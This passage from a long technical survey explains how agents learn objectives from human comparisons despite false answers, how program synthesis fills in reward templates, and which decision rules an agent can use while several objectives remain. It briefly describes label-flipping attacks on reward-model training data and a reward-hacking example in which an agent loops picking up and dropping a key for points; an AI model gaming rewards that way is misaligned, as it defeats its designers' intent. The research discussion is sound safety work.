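Values outside the table get six votes or fewer. The strict cut leaves a narrow range that excludes the true value, while the conservative cut leaves a range five times as wide, from 1.75 to 4.25, that includes it. If the person had also been wrong about the tie at 3.25, the true value would have had only seven votes, and the conservative cut would have removed it too.

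### Results with false answers

Xie and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks: a cart swings up a pole, a two-legged figure walks, a humanoid stands up from the floor, a robot hand turns a cube, a robot hand turns a bunny-shaped object, and a four-legged robot rears up on its hind legs. In place of a human, a program compared segments using the true reward function and reversed a random selection of the answers in each batch.

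The baseline adapts PEBBLE, a 2021 preference-learning algorithm. It fits three reward networks to all the answers with the Bradley–Terry formula and uses the same planner. The table gives average scores over five runs, with the baseline first and batch cutting second.

| Task | Planning with the true reward | No false answers | 10% false | 20% false | 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 149 | 143 / 138 | 101 / 137 | 52 / 131 | 43 / 111 |
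| Walking | 473 | 444 / 459 | 421 / 441 | 402 / 447 | 277 / 417 |
| Standing up | 210 | 107 / 135 | 86 / 148 | 84 / 118 | 69 / 107 |

With true answers, batch cutting and the baseline scored similarly on the first two tasks. With 30 per cent false answers, the baseline lost 70 per cent of its score on the cart and pole, while batch cutting lost 19 per cent. On the other three tasks, batch cutting came closer than the baseline to the score achieved by planning with the true reward, both with true answers and with 20 per cent false ones. On the four-legged robot, for example, batch cutting scored −44 with true answers and −76 with false ones, while the baseline scored −62 and −101. Planning with the true reward scored −31.

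The advantage is large, but the experiment does not show how much of it comes from the cut. Batch cutting used 16 networks and the baseline only three, and a larger ensemble may help by itself. A separate test on the walking task isolates the effect of tolerance better. With 20 per cent of answers false, performance dropped sharply when γ was 0, but a γ of 0.3 did little harm.

### The price of tolerance

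In the example with ten ties, the conservative rule leaves half the range, while the strict rule cuts it from 5 to 0.5, a tenth of its width. If later batches spread their ties evenly over the remaining range, the conservative rule needs three or four batches to narrow the range as much as the strict rule does in one. Xie and colleagues also expected a higher γ to require more questions, so they allowed 50 batches for the cart and pole with true answers and 80 with 20 per cent false ones. For walking, they allowed 80 and 120.

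The proof of the question bound doesn't cover the conservative version, because it assumes that the objectives left in the set match every answer in a batch. Xie and colleagues prove that conservative cuts keep the true objective in the set, but not how quickly they remove the others.

Mathematicians know exactly how many extra questions are needed to allow for a wrong answer in a simpler setting, a guessing game posed by Stanisław Ulam. One player thinks of a whole number up to a million, and the other has to find it with yes-or-no questions. Twenty questions are enough if all the answers are true. If one answer may be a lie, the questioner needs 25, as *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (2007) recounts. The questioner keeps one list of numbers that fit every answer and another of numbers that fit all but one.

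A counting argument explains the five extra questions. With k questions, the lie can come at any of k points or not at all, so each number has k + 1 possible histories. The k answers can distinguish at most 2ᵏ histories, so N numbers require N(k + 1) ≤ 2ᵏ. For a million numbers, the smallest such k is 25. *Error-Tolerant Exact Query Learning of Finite Set Partitions with Same-Cluster Oracle* (2023) reports that this condition is also sufficient for any even N. Tolerating a known, small number of lies therefore takes few extra questions, but tolerating a fixed share of false answers takes many more, because the number of lies grows with the number of questions.

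The cap γ must also hold in every batch, not just on average. If each answer independently has a 20 per cent chance of being false, 32 per cent of batches of ten will contain more than two false answers. With γ = 0.2, the true objective then has only about a 2 per cent chance of satisfying the rule in ten batches in a row. Raising γ to 0.3 reduces the share of batches that exceed the cap to 12 per cent. But γ must stay well below 0.5. Each of the ten votes goes to either an objective or its negation, so if five votes were enough, at least one of the two would survive any batch.

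Real people may also make more mistakes as learning progresses, because the questions that divide a narrow set compare options they value almost equally. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person choosing between routes that differ in value by 0.25 picks the worse one 44 per cent of the time. A fixed γ of 0.2 will eventually fail for such a person, though by then the surviving objectives may be close enough to the true one for most purposes. The experiments did not test the effect of a rising error rate, because the simulated human made mistakes at the same rate on easy and hard questions.

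Designers cannot easily tell from a trained model how many of its training labels were wrong. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in part of a dataset of human judgements about chatbot replies, then trained reward models on it. With 10 per cent of the labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, too little to alert anyone checking the data. The gap in score between preferred and rejected replies shrank more. Swapping about 16 per cent of the labels halved it for one model, although halving it for a larger model took about 33 per cent.

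### Lowering weights instead of cutting

A Bayesian learner avoids permanent removal by lowering an objective's weight when it conflicts with an answer. If the learner assumes that each answer is false with probability 0.2, whatever the question, an objective that conflicts with the answer loses a factor of four relative to one that matches it. In the example with two mistakes, the range from 2.75 to 3.25 gets about 60 per cent of the probability, and the range containing the true value about 4 per cent. The learner then favours the wrong values, but more true answers can reverse this. The conservative cut treats all values from 1.75 to 4.25 equally, which keeps the true one but ignores the difference between values with eight votes and values with ten.

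The conservative cut works no matter which answers are false, even if an opponent chooses them, as long as each batch contains few enough of them. But the Bayesian calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. If the person makes the same mistake every time a certain kind of question comes up, each repetition lowers the weight of the true objective by another factor of four.

The choice also changes how a program measures its uncertainty. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) gives a method for each case. If the answers are error-free, the program looks for disagreement among the reward functions that still fit them. If the answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the program trains an ensemble and measures how much the predicted probabilities vary.

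Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, combine a confidence set with weights on the comparisons. They assume that people make ordinary mistakes according to a known formula, and that an adversary who sees each answer can also reverse up to C of them over the whole run. This handles close calls better than a fixed γ, because ordinary mistakes about nearly equal options do not count towards C. The learner's confidence set contains the objectives close enough to its current estimate, and the learner widens the set to allow for C reversals. It also sets each comparison's weight before seeing the answer, giving less weight to comparisons that involve poorly explored combinations of features, where one reversed answer could shift the estimate most.

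Ni and Lai judge a policy by its average result in the worst share α of cases. Over K rounds of learning, with d features, the main terms of their bound on total regret are

(d/κ) × √(K/α) + dC/(κα)

where κ reflects how sharply people's answers respond to differences in value. The first term is the cost of learning from honest but noisy answers, and the second is the cost of the reversals. If C is a fixed number, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as K grows. If the adversary can reverse a fixed share of all answers, the second term grows as fast as K, and the bound no longer promises that the average regret will vanish. Caring more about bad outcomes makes reversals costlier too. Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the first term by about 3 and the second by 10. In experiments with four kinds of attack, the weighted method had lower total regret than a version that widened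 the set but weighted all comparisons equally.

### Mistakes that come from particular people

When several people give feedback, some may be much less reliable than others. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) learns a trust value for each person along with the objective. The learner accepts a person's answers if their value is positive, mostly ignores them if it is near zero, and reverses them if it is negative. Someone who always gives the wrong answer is then as informative as someone who is always right. In four simulated control tasks, the method learned good policies in cases where PEBBLE, which weighted everyone equally, failed.

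Reversing the sign of every trust value and of the objective leaves all the predicted answers unchanged, so the designers cannot tell from the answers alone which people are honest. Armstrong and Mindermann identified this problem. To deal with it, the designers have to assume something about the group, for example that most members usually mean what they say.

People may also disagree because they want different things. Suppose half the answers come from a gardener with λ = 1 and half from one with λ = 3.5. When two routes tie at a λ between those values, the gardeners give opposite answers, so no single λ can match more than about half of the answers to such questions. Treating the mismatches as mistakes would require a γ of about 0.5, where the conservative cut stops working. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of a single objective. It trains several reward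 networks and combines them with weights that depend on the trajectory, so that conflicting answers don't all have to fit one average. This predicted preferences more reliably than single networks in simulated walking and manipulation tasks, and led to better policies.

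## How does program synthesis find an objective nobody can write down?

Finding neural networks that fit the answers was the hard part of keeping a consistent set. The search is easier when each objective is a short program, because software can solve directly for its missing parts. This is a form of program synthesis, which *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) defines as automatically finding a program that satisfies what a user wants. The user may express this through formal rules, demonstrations, or examples of inputs and outputs. *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) calls FlashFill, which learns text transformations from a few examples, a classic of the field.

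### An objective with blanks

In sketching, a common technique, an engineer writes most of the program and leaves blanks for a constraint solver to fill. The solver takes conditions on the unknowns and looks for values that meet all of them, or for a proof that no such values exist. A SAT solver handles unknowns that are either true or false, and an SMT solver also handles arithmetic.

The garden robot's objective, time saved minus λ times damage, is already a program with one blank. Suppose its designers suspect that damage matters more above some threshold t. They could write

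value = time − λ × damage − μ × max(damage − t, 0)

and leave λ, μ and t blank. The person's preference for B over A then becomes a condition on the blanks:

7 − 2λ − μ × max(2 − t, 0) ≥ 10 − 6λ − μ × max(6 − t, 0)

One solution is λ = 2.5 with μ = 0. Another is λ = 0.2, μ = 1 and t = 3, although the original template ruled out every λ below 0.75. The two solutions rank B differently against a route that saves 9 and causes 3 units of damage. That route scores 1.5 to B's 2 under the first solution, and 8.4 to B's 6.6 under the second. A solver can search for pairs of routes that the remaining objectives rank differently, and ask the person which route in each pair is better. If it proves that there are no such pairs, the remaining objectives all rank the routes the same way.

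### Searching for designs and objectives together

Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative Synthesis*, applied this idea to computer networks. A network architect has to decide how much traffic to send along each path. Carrying more traffic in total (throughput) tends to mean longer delays (latency). In their main example, a design consists of 220 bandwidth values. The architect knows the hard limits, such as the capacity of each link, but has trouble writing down how much delay a gain in throughput is worth. The template for the objective therefore has six blanks, a to f:

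a × throughput − b × max(throughput − c, 0) − d × latency − e × max(latency − f, 0)

Extra throughput counts for less above c, and extra latency counts for more above f. A template with unlimited "if" conditions could fit any finite set of answers, but Wang and colleagues note that the space of programs it allows can be too large to search efficiently. As with Aldo's unrestricted rules, answers about some cases would also give no information about the others.

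In 2019, members of the same team proposed a simple elimination method. It found two objectives that fit all the answers but disagreed about a pair of designs, asked the architect about that pair, and repeated. When Wang and colleagues tested it, the resulting designs achieved only about 60 per cent of the best possible value and hardly improved during the first 100 questions. The method did not select for informative questions or good designs, so it could ask many questions about designs that no architect would choose.

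Their new algorithm searches for objectives and designs together. It keeps a Pareto candidate set, a list that pairs each candidate objective with the best design the program can find under it. The program can ask two kinds of question:

- **Compare** shows two designs and asks which is better, or whether they are equally good.
- **Propose** shows one design and asks whether it is better than the running best, the best design the architect has confirmed so far. If the answer is yes, the new design becomes the running best.

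The architect can stop at any time and take the running best. When the list gets short, a solver looks for another objective that fits every answer and ranks some new design above the running best. An optimiser then improves that design under the new objective.

### Scoring a question

Wang and colleagues illustrate the choice of question with five objectives and three designs, P₀, P₁ and P₂. R is the running best.

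| Objective | Ranking, from worst to best | Best design |
|---|---|---|
| O₀ | P₀, R, P₁, P₂ | P₂ |
| O₁ | P₁, P₀, R, P₂ | P₂ |
| O₂ | P₁ and P₂ tied, R, P₀ | P₀ |
| O₃ | R, P₀, P₂, P₁ | P₁ |
| O₄ | R, P₀, P₁, P₂ | P₂ |

A question's score is the number of candidate designs that its least helpful answer would remove. Suppose the program proposes P₂. A "no" leaves only O₂, which ranks P₂ below R, so P₁ and P₂ drop out. A "yes" rules out O₂. The program also drops O₀, O₁ and O₄, because P₂ is already the best design under each of them and further questions could not improve on it. Only O₃ and its design P₁ remain. Either answer removes two designs, so the score is 2.

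Comparing P₁ with P₂ also scores 2, since each of the three possible answers leaves only one design. No other question scores more than 1. Proposing P₀, for example, could get a "yes" that leaves both P₁ and P₂ as candidates. The program breaks the tie by proposing P₂, which may also improve the running best.

Because the score counts designs, separating objectives that share a best design, like λ = 1 and λ = 2.5 in the garden, does not raise a question's score. Other methods score questions by the regret they could prevent. The candidate set is also smaller than the consistent set. After a "yes" to P₂, the program drops three objectives that fit the answer, and one of them may be the true one. This does no harm if the architect needs only one design for this network. Those objectives could matter again for a different network, but a solver could recover them from the list of answers the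 program keeps.

### How good the designs are

Wang and colleagues show a run in which a simulated architect answers according to the template with a = 2, b = 1, c = 350, d = 9, e = 10 and f = 28. They measure a design's quality as the share of all possible designs it equals or beats. The last column of the table applies the architect's objective to the same designs.

| After question | Throughput | Latency | Quality of the running best | Value of the running best |
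|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 205.2 | 10.3 | 32.8% | 317.7 |
| 2 | 470.2 | 33.0 | 73.6% | 473.2 |
| 3 | 385.2 | 24.5 | 92.8% | 514.7 |
| 7 | 392.9 | 25.3 | 97.8% | 515.2 |

The 97.8 per cent is a rank, while the 60 per cent for simple elimination is a share of the best possible value, so the two figures are not comparable. The first design in the run has 62 per cent of the value of the last, but it equals or beats only a third of all designs. Measured by value, simple elimination was therefore roughly as good as the new algorithm's first proposal. Between the third question and the seventh, quality rose by five percentage points and value by only 0.1 per cent. The run also passed over a slightly better design, worth 516.9, which the architect preferred in the sixth question, because that question was a Compare and the answer to a Compare never changes the running best.

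Wang and colleagues prove that after n questions the median quality is at least

2^(−1/(n + 1))

which is about 0.94 for n = 10. Every question removes at least one candidate, so the final design is the best of at least n + 1 random ones. The chance that all n + 1 have quality below q is q^(n + 1), and setting this to one half gives the formula. The guarantee is modest, since an architect who looked at 11 random designs and kept the best would do equally well with ten comparisons. Wang and colleagues also construct cases in which no question can remove more than one candidate, so no better bound holds in general.

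The algorithm does better on sortable problems. A problem is sortable if, for example, it has two metrics with diminishing returns and any two designs can be blended into an intermediate one. The candidates then form a line from high throughput to low latency, and designs score higher on each objective the closer they are to that objective's best design. Comparing the two middle candidates removes about half the list. In the bound, the gap between median quality and 1 shrinks by about a third with each question. Ignoring constant factors, ten questions are then equivalent to choosing among 58 random designs instead of 11.

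Net10Q, the system built on this algorithm, prepares a pool of up to 1,000 objectives and their best designs in advance, so it works with a sample of the set. Wang and colleagues tested it with simulated architects on four kinds of design problem, two of them sortable, and seven real network layouts. It needed at most five questions to match the quality that a baseline reached in ten. The baseline proposed the best designs for randomly chosen objectives and did not use the answers to eliminate objectives. Where the researchers could compute the true optimum, Net10Q's designs achieved at least 99 per cent of its value. The tests were favourable in that the true objective always fitted the template.

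Net10Q also performed fairly well when the simulated architect misjudged designs at random. The system runs copies of the algorithm that each ignore some answers at random, and if no objective fits all the answers, it uses the copy that kept the most answers. But if some objectives still fit after a false answer, the system doesn't switch to a copy, so it misses the error just as the strict cut does.

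A pilot study with 17 people, most of them network researchers or practitioners, tested objectives that did not come from a template. Each participant chose a policy for dividing bandwidth among four classes of traffic and answered up to ten questions. All 14 participants who were asked said that the final design was at least somewhat consistent with their policy; the other three took part before the researchers added that question. Net10Q always found an objective that fitted all of a person's answers, although fitting ten answers is not a hard test for a flexible template. The study had no comparison group, so it shows that people can use the method but not that it gives them better designs than another method would.

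### Objectives with memory

Some tasks need a reward that depends on what has already happened. A robot that has to bring paper to a desk, for example, should be rewarded for arriving only if it has already picked up the paper. A reward machine is a small automaton whose current state records this progress. Events such as "has the paper" or "at the desk" move it to another state and determine the reward. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) explains that standard reinforcement learning algorithms work if the agent tracks the machine's state along with its own surroundings, because the reward then no longer depends on the past.

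Learning algorithms for automata usually build on L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* relies on a teacher that answers two kinds of query. For a membership query, the teacher gives the correct label for a sequence of events. For an equivalence query, the teacher checks whether a complete automaton is right and, if it isn't, supplies a sequence that the automaton mislabels.

*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) replaces the labels with comparisons. Its algorithm, Remap, gives every sequence an unknown value. If the teacher considers two sequences equally good, Remap merges their unknowns, and otherwise it records which unknown is larger. Eventually the comparisons determine all the states and arrows, leaving only the outputs unknown. This partly finished machine stands for a set of machines. Suppose its outputs are x and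 y, the possible values are 0, 1 and 2, and the comparisons show that x is less than y. Then three machines fit, with outputs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. A solver picks one, and Remap presents it in an equivalence query.

Hsiung and colleagues prove that any other machine that fits the comparisons must have more states, and that Remap finds the smallest correct machine. If that machine has n states and k possible outputs, Remap needs at most n + k − 1 equivalence queries, which is seven for five states and three outputs. They tested Remap on 14 tasks in two grid worlds, such as delivering coffee and mail or collecting materials to build a tool. It always found the correct machine when the teacher could check a proposed machine completely. When the teacher could only test it on random sequences, the chance of success approached 1 as the number of tests grew.

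A human teacher would struggle with this procedure. Remap sorts its sequences by value, which would take about 1,460 comparisons for 1,000 sequences, according to the curve that Hsiung and colleagues fitted to their results. L* would need 1,000 labels. The teacher must always be consistent, and must also give the exact value of each counterexample, which is the kind of judgement that comparisons are supposed to spare people.

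Remap also assumes that people judge a sequence only by the machine's final output. Its successor Quintic, presented in *Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas, 2024), also handles people who add up, discount or multiply the outputs along the way. Comparing two totals may not show whether two unknown outputs are equal, so Quintic has to guess and backtrack when a guess fails. A complete search therefore takes a lot of computation.

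### Learning what is acceptable

Comparisons alone don't show whether a trajectory is good enough. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) therefore combines them with membership questions, which ask whether a single trajectory is acceptable. The paper's program learns a specification, which divides trajectories into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It assumes that a person never prefers an unacceptable trajectory to an acceptable one, so if the person prefers y to x, the program can discard every specification that accepts x and rejects y.

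The program repeats this until one specification remains. Shah and colleagues describe their method as an extension of version space learning. In one task, a robot that has been in water has to dry off before it visits a charging point. The researchers varied the weight given to a membership question relative to a comparison. Each time they doubled it, the program avoided some membership questions and made, on average, about two extra comparisons for each one avoided. This is worthwhile if people find comparisons easier and answer them more accurately, and Shah and colleagues cite earlier research to support this. In their own experiments, the teacher answering the questions was also a program.

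The method can also detect some false answers. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the solver can isolate the conflicting answers, and the program can drop them or ask the person to correct them.

### Keeping only the likeliest program

Many researchers who write objectives as programs keep only one of the programs that fit. In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, Zhou and Li (2022) ask an engineer to list the events that deserve a reward or penalty and leave the amounts blank. In one task, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. If picking up the key earns 2 and dropping it earns -1, the agent can gain 1 each time it does both, and may never go to the door. The engineer can prevent this by requiring the two amounts to add up to zero or less. Such a condition narrows the hypothesis space the way an answer to a question does, without the need to ask one.

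Zhou and Li fill the remaining blanks from expert demonstrations. A second program tries to distinguish the expert's trajectories from those that a candidate objective favours, and the search looks for the objective that makes them hardest to tell apart. Agents trained on the resulting objective performed very well on complex tasks after only a few demonstrations. But the method returns only the most likely program, so an agent that uses it has no record of which other programs the demonstrations allow. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) describes a newer system for robots, which also aims to find a single program. A language model proposes the program's structure, and a numerical search sets its parameters.

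### Checking the objective by reading it

A person can read a short program before a robot acts on it, which is impossible with the weights of a neural network. However, the evidence that reading reveals mistakes is weak. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people rules for a simulated game of capture the flag. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time, and shown as formulas, English text or decision trees. Participants judged whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. On average, they chose the right answer out of three 45 per cent of the time, and none of the three formats helped significantly. They also tended to approve the rules, so they were less accurate on the faulty ones.

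In *STL*, a follow-up with a similar title, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve performance with active learning, a standard teaching method. It made no significant difference, and accuracy averaged 65 per cent. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called such formal rules interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

Temporal logic is harder to read than a weighted sum of throughput and latency, so these results may understate how well people could check a simple objective. *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* also cites research finding that non-programmers could more easily inspect and edit a program when they could see its structure. A system can also ask people how the program should behave. In *Choose, Don't Label* (2026), users answer multiple-choice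 questions, such as whether a program should return one row per user or one per original record. The system identified the right program in every test task, while earlier methods failed on up to 36 per cent.

### Where the symbols come from

Every method so far starts with metrics or symbols that a person has chosen. If an architect cares how the network performs when a link breaks, no way of filling in the six blanks can express this, because the template includes only throughput and latency. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that a reward program may do exactly what its code specifies and still be misaligned if the available variables omit something important.

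*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) shows how a program could learn the symbols too. The method uses records of which states an expert passes through and how the expert acts. If the expert acts differently in the same place after two different histories, the machine must be in a different state after each. A SAT solver then searches for symbols and a machine that satisfy all these conditions.

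The method's guarantee requires knowing how the expert would act after every possible history up to a length equal to the number of states in the environment times the square of the largest number of states the machine may have. For a grid of 100 squares and a machine with at most three states, that is histories of up to 900 steps. Shehab and colleagues reduce this requirement by asking only for the trajectory extensions they need, but they demonstrate the method only on grid worlds. The symbols the method learns are just numbers, so a reader of the machine would first have to work out what each number stood for.

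## How should an agent choose an action while several objectives remain?

λ could still be anywhere between 0.75 and 5, so the garden robot cannot tell whether to take B, take C or wait. If the person has gone home, the robot cannot get more feedback to narrow this range. It needs a decision rule, which picks one policy given all the remaining objectives. Economists and mathematicians studied such rules long before anyone applied them to robots. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compares several of them by the axioms they satisfy. "Nature" means whatever the chooser doesn't know, which for the robot is the true objective.

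### The main decision rules

Let V_θ(π) be the value of policy π under objective θ, and let V*_θ be the highest value any policy can achieve under θ. Each rule in the table scores every policy and picks the one with the best score.

| Rule | Score of a policy π | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | average of V_θ(π), weighting each θ by its probability | highest |
| Maximin | minimum of V_θ(π) over all θ in the set | highest |
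| Minimax regret | maximum of V*_θ − V_θ(π) over all θ in the set | lowest |
| Percentile | largest x for which V_θ(π) ≥ x with probability at least 1 − α | highest |
| Tail risk | average of V_θ(π) over the worst share α of the probability | highest |

Unanimity works differently. It starts from a status quo d, such as waiting, and lets the agent switch to π only if

V_θ(π) ≥ V_θ(d) for every θ in the set

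with a strict inequality for at least one θ. The same idea appears in a theory of human choice. Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory*, does not require people to be able to rank every pair of options, and assumes that they leave the status quo only for something they prefer to it.

Maximizing expected value gives the best average result if the probabilities are right, so it suits an agent that makes many small decisions. But it doesn't account for how much the objectives disagree, because averaging values over the set gives the same result as planning with one averaged reward function. In the garden, the robot would choose as if it had discarded every objective except the one with λ = 2.875, the midpoint of the range.

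Maximin needs no probabilities and guarantees a minimum value whichever remaining objective is true. This guarantee matters most when a bad outcome is irreversible. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car. Passengers would want more than a car that usually avoids crashes, so its designers may accept a slower car that avoids catastrophe even in unlikely situations.

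Minimax regret also needs no probabilities. Regan and Boutilier (2012) explain in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* that if the chosen policy's largest regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ under any objective in the set. An objective under which every policy does equally badly does not affect the choice, because every policy has zero regret under it.

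Designers can set how cautious the percentile and tail-risk rules are by choosing α. Rigter describes a doctor choosing between an aggressive treatment, which has the best outcome for most patients but harms a few, and a gentler one. A small α favours the gentler treatment. The percentile score does not depend on how bad the outcomes below that percentile are. With α at 5 per cent, a policy worth 10 with probability 96 per cent scores 10, whether it is worth 9 or minus a million in the remaining cases. The tail-risk score, which financial analysts call conditional value at risk, includes those cases.

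Unanimity ensures that a switch cannot make things worse than the status quo under any remaining objective. It also requires knowing only which of two options is better under each objective.

### What the garden robot does

The table gives the scores for λ between 0.75 and 5, with all values equally likely for the rules that use probabilities.

| Route | Average value | Worst value | Largest regret | Average over the worst half |
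|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −7.25 | −20 | 20 | −13.63 |
| B | 1.25 | −3 | 3 | −0.88 |
| C | 1.125 | −1 | 2.25 | 0.06 |
| D (wait) | 0 | 0 | 5.5 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes expected value chooses B by a small margin. Under maximin, it waits, because every other option has a negative value at λ = 5. Under minimax regret, it chooses C, which is never more than 2.25 below the best option. By comparison, waiting could forgo a gain of 5.5 if λ is 0.75, and B could do 3 worse than waiting if λ is 5.

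Under the tail-risk rule, the robot waits if α is below about 47 per cent, takes C if α is between 47 and 94 per cent, and takes B above that. Under the percentile rule, it switches actions at about 24 and 47 per cent.

The robot also waits under the unanimity rule, because C is worse than waiting when λ exceeds 4 and B is worse than waiting when λ exceeds 3.5. But this result depends on the status quo. If A were the robot's usual route, the robot would switch to B, which is at least as good as A for every λ in the set. It would then stay with B, because neither C nor waiting is better than B under every objective.

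These results assume that the robot commits to one option. If it takes B with probability 0.29 and C with probability 0.71, its largest expected regret falls from 2.25 to 1.59, because B does better at the low end of the range and C at the high end. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that a randomised policy can also have less regret than every deterministic one when the transition probabilities are uncertain.

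Under minimax regret, even an option the robot never takes can change its choice. Suppose the robot can now also take the route that saves 12 and causes 4 units of damage. That route is worth 9 at λ = 0.75, so C's largest regret rises to 5.75 and B's to 3.5. The robot rejects the new route because it could be 8 worse than waiting, at λ = 5. But it now takes B instead of C, although it has learned nothing about the value of the lawn. One defense of the rule is that a cautious choice gives up more once a quick route is available. Under expected value or maximin, the new route would not change the robot's choice.

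### Computing minimax regret

A realistic problem has too many policies to list, and the consistent set usually contains infinitely many objectives. Regan and Boutilier represent a policy by its visitation frequencies f, which record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The value of the policy is then r · f, the sum of each reward multiplied by its frequency. If the consistent set is a polytope, the task is to

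minimise δ, subject to r · g − r · f ≤ δ for every policy g and every objective r in the set

The program cannot check infinitely many constraints, so it starts with few or none and adds them as needed, in two alternating steps:

1. The master problem, a linear program, finds the policy whose largest regret is smallest against a short list of objectives and their best policies.
2. The adversary, a second program, searches the whole consistent set for the objective under which this policy has the most regret, and returns that objective with its best policy.

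If the adversary finds more regret than the master problem calculated, the program adds the new pair to the list and solves the master problem again. Otherwise the policy violates no constraint, and the search ends.

The garden robot needs three rounds if it has to commit to one route. The list starts empty, so the master problem may return any route, say A. The adversary returns λ = 5, where waiting is best and A has a regret of 20. With only λ = 5 on the list, the master problem returns waiting, which has no regret there. The adversary then returns λ = 0.75, where B is best and waiting has a regret of 5.5. Across these two values of λ, C has the smallest maximum regret, 2.25. The adversary cannot find a λ that makes C's regret larger, so the search ends with two values of λ on the list.

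The adversary's step takes most of the computing time because it has to find an objective and its best policy together, which requires a yes-or-no variable for every combination of state and action. Regan and Boutilier could therefore compute exact answers only for small problems. Letting these variables take fractional values made the computation much faster, with an average error in minimax regret well under 10 per cent on randomly generated problems. Stopping early is another option, because the gap between the master problem's figure and the adversary's shrank quickly in the first rounds.

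Maximin takes less computation, but in the same experiments minimax regret policies came much closer to the best possible value under the true objective. Some of this advantage may have come from better questions, since Regan and Boutilier also used the regret calculation to choose what to ask.

Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, prove that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general algorithm is known. This holds even for a single deterministic policy and a finite list of possible environments, which may differ in their rewards and transitions. Their algorithm still finds exact answers by ruling out large groups of policies at once. It can also prepare several policies, so that an operator can pick one when the uncertainty resolves shortly before the start. In their tests, adding a second policy consistently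 reduced regret the most, often to nearly zero. In the garden, for example, if the person will reveal λ just before the robot leaves, preparing both B and D gives a largest regret of 0.5, compared with 2.25 for C alone.

### Zero points and scales

Maximin compares values across objectives, but comparisons of routes do not put those values on a common scale. Suppose the garden has 10 units of lawn, and the designers reward undamaged lawn instead of penalising damage. The value of an option becomes time saved + λ × (10 − damage). This adds 10λ to every option, so each objective ranks the options as before. The designers could also divide each objective by its λ, which measures value in units of lawn instead of time and again preserves every ranking. The table shows how the first change affects maximin and how the second affects minimax regret.

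| Route | Worst value, penalising damage | Worst value, rewarding undamaged lawn | Largest regret, in units of time | Largest regret, in units of lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | 13 | 20 | 4 |
| B | −3 | 13 | 3 | 0.6 |
| C | −1 | 10.75 | 2.25 | 3 |
| D (wait) | 0 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 7.33 |

Moving the zero point turns maximin from the most cautious rule into one that is indifferent between A and B. The worst λ changes from 5, where damage is penalized most, to 0.75, where intact lawn is worth least. Minimax regret stays the same, because the extra 10λ cancels out when the robot subtracts one value from another under the same objective. Decision theorists have an axiom, called column linearity, that adding a constant to every option's value in one state of nature should not change the choice.

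Regret depends on the scale instead. Dividing by λ shrinks all the differences at λ = 5 and enlarges those at λ = 0.75, so missed gains count for more and damage for less. Minimax regret then selects B instead of C. Expected value also depends on the scale, although it happens to select B with either unit. Neither change affects unanimity, because it uses only the sign of each difference.

People's answers only partly determine the scale and zero point of an objective. A learner can infer the scale from a person's mistakes if they follow the Bradley–Terry formula and the learner knows how noisy the person is. It cannot infer the scale from error-free comparisons, and Skalse and colleagues add that the same is true of error-free choices between gambles, such as C for certain against an even chance of A or waiting. Comparisons of whole trips from the same start never determine the zero point.

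An agent can use a reference behaviour as the missing zero point for each objective. It subtracts the reference's value from the value of every option, which cancels any added constant. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does this when planning for the worst case in a confidence set of reward functions. The method needs the reference because comparisons measure the uncertainty in the difference between two trajectories' rewards, but not in either reward alone.

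The decision then depends on the reference. If the reference is waiting, an agent using maximin waits. If the reference is B, the agent takes B, because A, C and D could be worse than B by 17, 2.25 and 5.5 respectively. The reference always scores 0, so the agent chooses another option only if that option is at least as good under every objective, which makes maximin with a reference nearly the same rule as unanimity.

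*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes calling a result harmful if it falls below the "baseline value", which is the expected value if nobody deploys an agent. It argues that the best possible result is a poor reference because a suboptimal result can still be beneficial. Minimax regret has this weakness because it compares each action with the best one available. In the garden, C's regret is largest at λ = 0.75, where it reaches 2.25, but C is still worth 3.25 more than waiting. At λ = 5, C's regret is only 1, even though C does harm relative to waiting.

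Marklund and colleagues measure how catastrophic a result is on a scale from baseline value down to "orthogonal value", the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. They reject the worst possible result as a reference because only a malicious agent would aim for it, and most alignment research concerns agents that cause harm as a by-product of pursuing the wrong goal. A robot that knocks over a vase causes a result slightly below the baseline, while one that undoes most of the benefits of past human activity causes a result near orthogonal value.

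### Inverse Reward Design

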